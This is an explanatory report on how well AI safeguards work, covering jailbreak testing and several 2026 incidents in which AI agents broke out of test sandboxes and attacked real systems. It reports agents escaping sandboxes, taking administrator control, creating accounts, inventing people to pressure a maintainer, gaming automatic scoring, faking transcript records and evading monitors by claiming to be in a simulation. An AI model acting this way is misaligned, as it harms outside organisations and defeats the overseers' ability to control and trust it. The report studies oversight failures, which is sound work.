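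| Stop function | Usual where the developer runs the model. None for downloaded copies. | In the EU, for high-risk uses only, from December 2027. | Hardly. OpenAI's 35 seconds is its own figure. |
| Outside audit | Just beginning at Anthropic and OpenAI. | SB 53 doesn't require one. The EU's voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the White House accord is not binding. | Only once the auditors publish what they find. |

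## Tests and incidents that show whether safeguards work

Outsiders can't inspect most AI safeguards, but they can try to get past them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been doing this with frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the first two years of results.

Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards had become much harder to beat. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

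At that rate, a safeguard that used to last ten minutes would last nearly seven hours. An attacker as skilled as AISI's staff who gave up after an hour would beat the old safeguard but not the new one, while one who kept trying all weekend would beat both. Most people are less skilled, so the safeguards protect better against them than these times suggest. But anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and it will work for everyone until the developer blocks it.

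Protection also varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes. A model that refuses every question about biological weapons may still help with fraud, and seeing one company's chatbot refuse a request is little evidence that another company's chatbot would.

AI models have become more capable, so each successful bypass of their safeguards may now do more harm. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

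AISI's jailbreak tests measure how well safeguards stop people from misusing a model. But in the main incidents of 2026, AI agents caused harm without being asked to, while trying to complete tasks that developers or testers had given them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The main protection left was a sandbox without direct internet access, where agents could get software only from an internal store.

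OpenAI reports that agents escaped the sandbox by finding a previously unknown flaw in the software store and using it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

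The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of these may be impossible. METR concluded that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem:

- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet through the software store. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online when they shouldn't have.
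- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **July 5:** After the store crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents began getting out again, through a different flaw.

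The June alert is the most informative of these for anyone who relies on an off switch. The staff knew which test was responsible and could have stopped it, but decided not to. They may have thought that hacking by the agents was normal in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Stopping the test would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate further, though it might not have prevented the breach, since the agents later used another flaw.

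Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about suspicious activity in its systems.

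By then, agents had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said the company had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI still stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. This is some evidence that people can stop agents that have taken over part of a system. It is weaker evidence that people could stop an AI that tries to prevent its own shutdown, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

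Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the tests. Even on its own computers, a company can switch off only the copies it knows about. OpenAI believed by July 23 that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version.

### A safeguard that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. Each model had been trying to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network.

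The safeguard was again supposed to be isolation from the internet, and Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Both companies relied on a protection that neither had put in place. In the formula for residual risk, they were wrong about *q*, the chance that a safeguard exists, even though they could check far more easily than the public can.

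Anthropic didn't find the three cases until July 23 and 24, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a set of records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

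One outside safeguard did work, but too slowly. A Claude model had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's security system automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that computer to get further into the company's systems.

The models' own judgment was an unreliable safeguard. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic at first saw this as a hopeful sign about its newer models. When researchers later reran the model from earlier points in the same test, it usually carried on attacking. In July, Anthropic had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It later blamed the models too, for recklessness and for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet.

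### The 122 test runs at AISI

AISI had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm in the outside world, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

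The 8% is an average over very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages don't measure how often products on sale misbehave. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Some of the instructions also contained mistakes that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. The runs show what the models sometimes do without one layer of protection. If the filters had been on and had stopped nine of the ten runs, for instance, the overall rate would have been below 1%, but AISI didn't test how many they would stop.

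The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. Repeating the test could therefore easily produce a rate well above or below 8%.

No agent in AISI's sandbox tried to break into the institute's other systems. But the sandbox wasn't meant to stop agents from using the internet, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual data leaving one of the machines.

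Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, on the same day as AISI, a second outside testing organisation disclosed cases from July.

### Slow to notice, quick to stop

In the three best-documented incidents, people stopped the tests soon after they recognised the problem. Recognising it took much longer.

| Incident | Main protection in place | Did it work? | Who noticed first? | First known intrusion to alarm | Alarm to stop |
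|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandbox without direct internet access | No. Agents found a way out. | Hugging Face | 8 days | About 1 day |
| Anthropic's four cases | None. The isolation was missing. | – | Anthropic, from old records | About 7 months for the earliest | Same day |
| AISI's test runs | Sandbox around AISI's other systems | Yes, but it left the internet open. | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour |

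*For OpenAI, the alarm is the alert of July 19, and the table leaves out the earlier warnings.*

Anthropic's fast stop did little for the organisations attacked in the earliest cases, because those attacks had ended months before. All three organisations running the tests could already halt them, so having someone watch the agents would have helped more than a better off switch. OpenAI still listed faster shutdown of tests among its planned improvements in August, and in November it announced Control Room, its stop function for research.

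### Incidents from September to November

YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported in September that Australia was carrying out a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. As in the Hugging Face case, the agent had got past restrictions during testing. A report from a small news outlet is weak evidence, and the investigation should establish much more reliably how long the intrusion lasted and who first noticed it.

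In an October case, AI agents got round a safeguard that people had added after the trouble began. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the maths test. Epoch AI noticed and counted 36,411 requests to a single test address in three hours.

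The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised that it was a copy, found the real site and went back to it. When they lost direct access, they tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The agents were told never to give up, which makes this an extreme test, though an impatient customer might write a similar instruction.

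Reports in November covered products that people already use, in conditions closer to ordinary use than those of the earlier incidents. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes findings by NewCore, an AI agent security company. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on NewCore staff accounts, although one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any employee data, so the access limits worked where the instructions had failed. NewCore has a commercial interest in such findings, but the same article also cites Reuters on complaints from Meta employees. One said that Meta's agent, Muse, had read private Signal messages without permission. Meta called such cases isolated.

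### Whether the usual safeguards would have helped

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that the safeguards in their released products would have prevented most of this, and some evidence supports them. OpenAI ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on a set of records from the Hugging Face attack. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another early experiment, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's released models made agents up to about 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

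Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did. It would have cut 700 attackers to about 7, and according to METR, a single agent started the main message board the others used to organise. OpenAI also ran these experiments itself, after it knew what to look for.

Anthropic's results are more mixed, which makes them more believable. Anthropic tested several protections on the first three of its cases:

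| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Hacking filters from a released model, Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Automatic checks on risky actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the PyPI case and caught the others |

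The last monitor failed because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the model was in a simulation and that no real harm was taking place. The same mistaken reasoning had made the model dangerous.

Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors depend on. METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both may be right if they examined different records or counted different things, but a company that relies on such logs needs to know which explanation is correct.

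Everyday refusals of harmful requests reduce misuse, so they also count in favour of safeguards. But we can learn little from them about an agent that starts hacking while doing a harmless task. The OpenAI agent that tried to break into the software store on May 8 had only been asked to fill in a spreadsheet.

### What the pauses show

After the incidents, OpenAI took several emergency measures. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's wider pause in August. OpenAI required the strictest security for any job involving Astra or hacking, and a significant number of jobs stayed on hold for longer, until staff could move them to safer systems.

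Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OODA Loop's article of the same title reports that the company also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause, but some still needed manual review or better monitoring.

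These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop work on their own computers. But a planned pause gives staff time to decide what to stop and in what order, and they wouldn't have that time in an emergency.

It is harder to judge whether developers are *willing* to stop, because some pauses hurt their business much more than others. OpenAI lost no customers when it shut down its research model, because it never meant to release it. Pausing some training for two weeks does more harm when competitors carry on. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of willingness, because it delayed sales. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it made the decision when the whole industry was under scrutiny.

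On June 27, before the public knew anything, OpenAI's staff could have stopped one test and lost very little, but they chose to let it run. A month later, after a public breach, the company stopped far more, at a much greater loss. The pauses therefore show that the company is willing to act once the danger is obvious and people are watching, but an off switch is most useful earlier, when an alert may still be a false alarm.

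None of these voluntary measures involved taking a popular product away from customers who depended on it. The closest case is the suspension of Fable 5, but that followed a government order, so it gives little evidence of what Anthropic would have done by itself.

People who hear about a pause have reason to be more confident in the developer's emergency measures but less confident in the safeguards it had already built in. OpenAI, for example, kept jobs on hold because their existing protections weren't good enough for Astra.

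### What incidents leave out

Most of the failures that safeguards prevent are probably never made public, so a list of incidents makes safeguards look worse than they are. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI did disclose one near miss in November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised person but never ran them.

Undetected failures have the opposite effect. Anthropic would have reported no break-ins in 2026 if it hadn't searched its records, and it found the fourth only because it was collecting files for METR. If another developer had five similar cases but never looked for them, it would report none, and anyone who ranked the two companies by known incidents would mistakenly trust that developer more.

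Companies also influence what outsiders can publish about them. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their review did not cover how the company handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the gaps it points out. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

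Later reviews had similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could veto the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research rather than about safeguards. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers can't check the conclusions for themselves.

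METR wants independent investigators to look into the causes of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

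The best-documented incidents also happened under unusual conditions, with testers telling agents to hack and switching off some of the agents' protections. When AISI published its findings, it had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Released products have more safeguards, but they also have far more users, who give them tasks that no tester has thought of and seldom check what the products do.

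Better tests may not solve this problem, because models can behave differently when they judge that a situation isn't real. Anthropic recreated the PyPI case in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might do so less often on the real internet, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 appears to have done.
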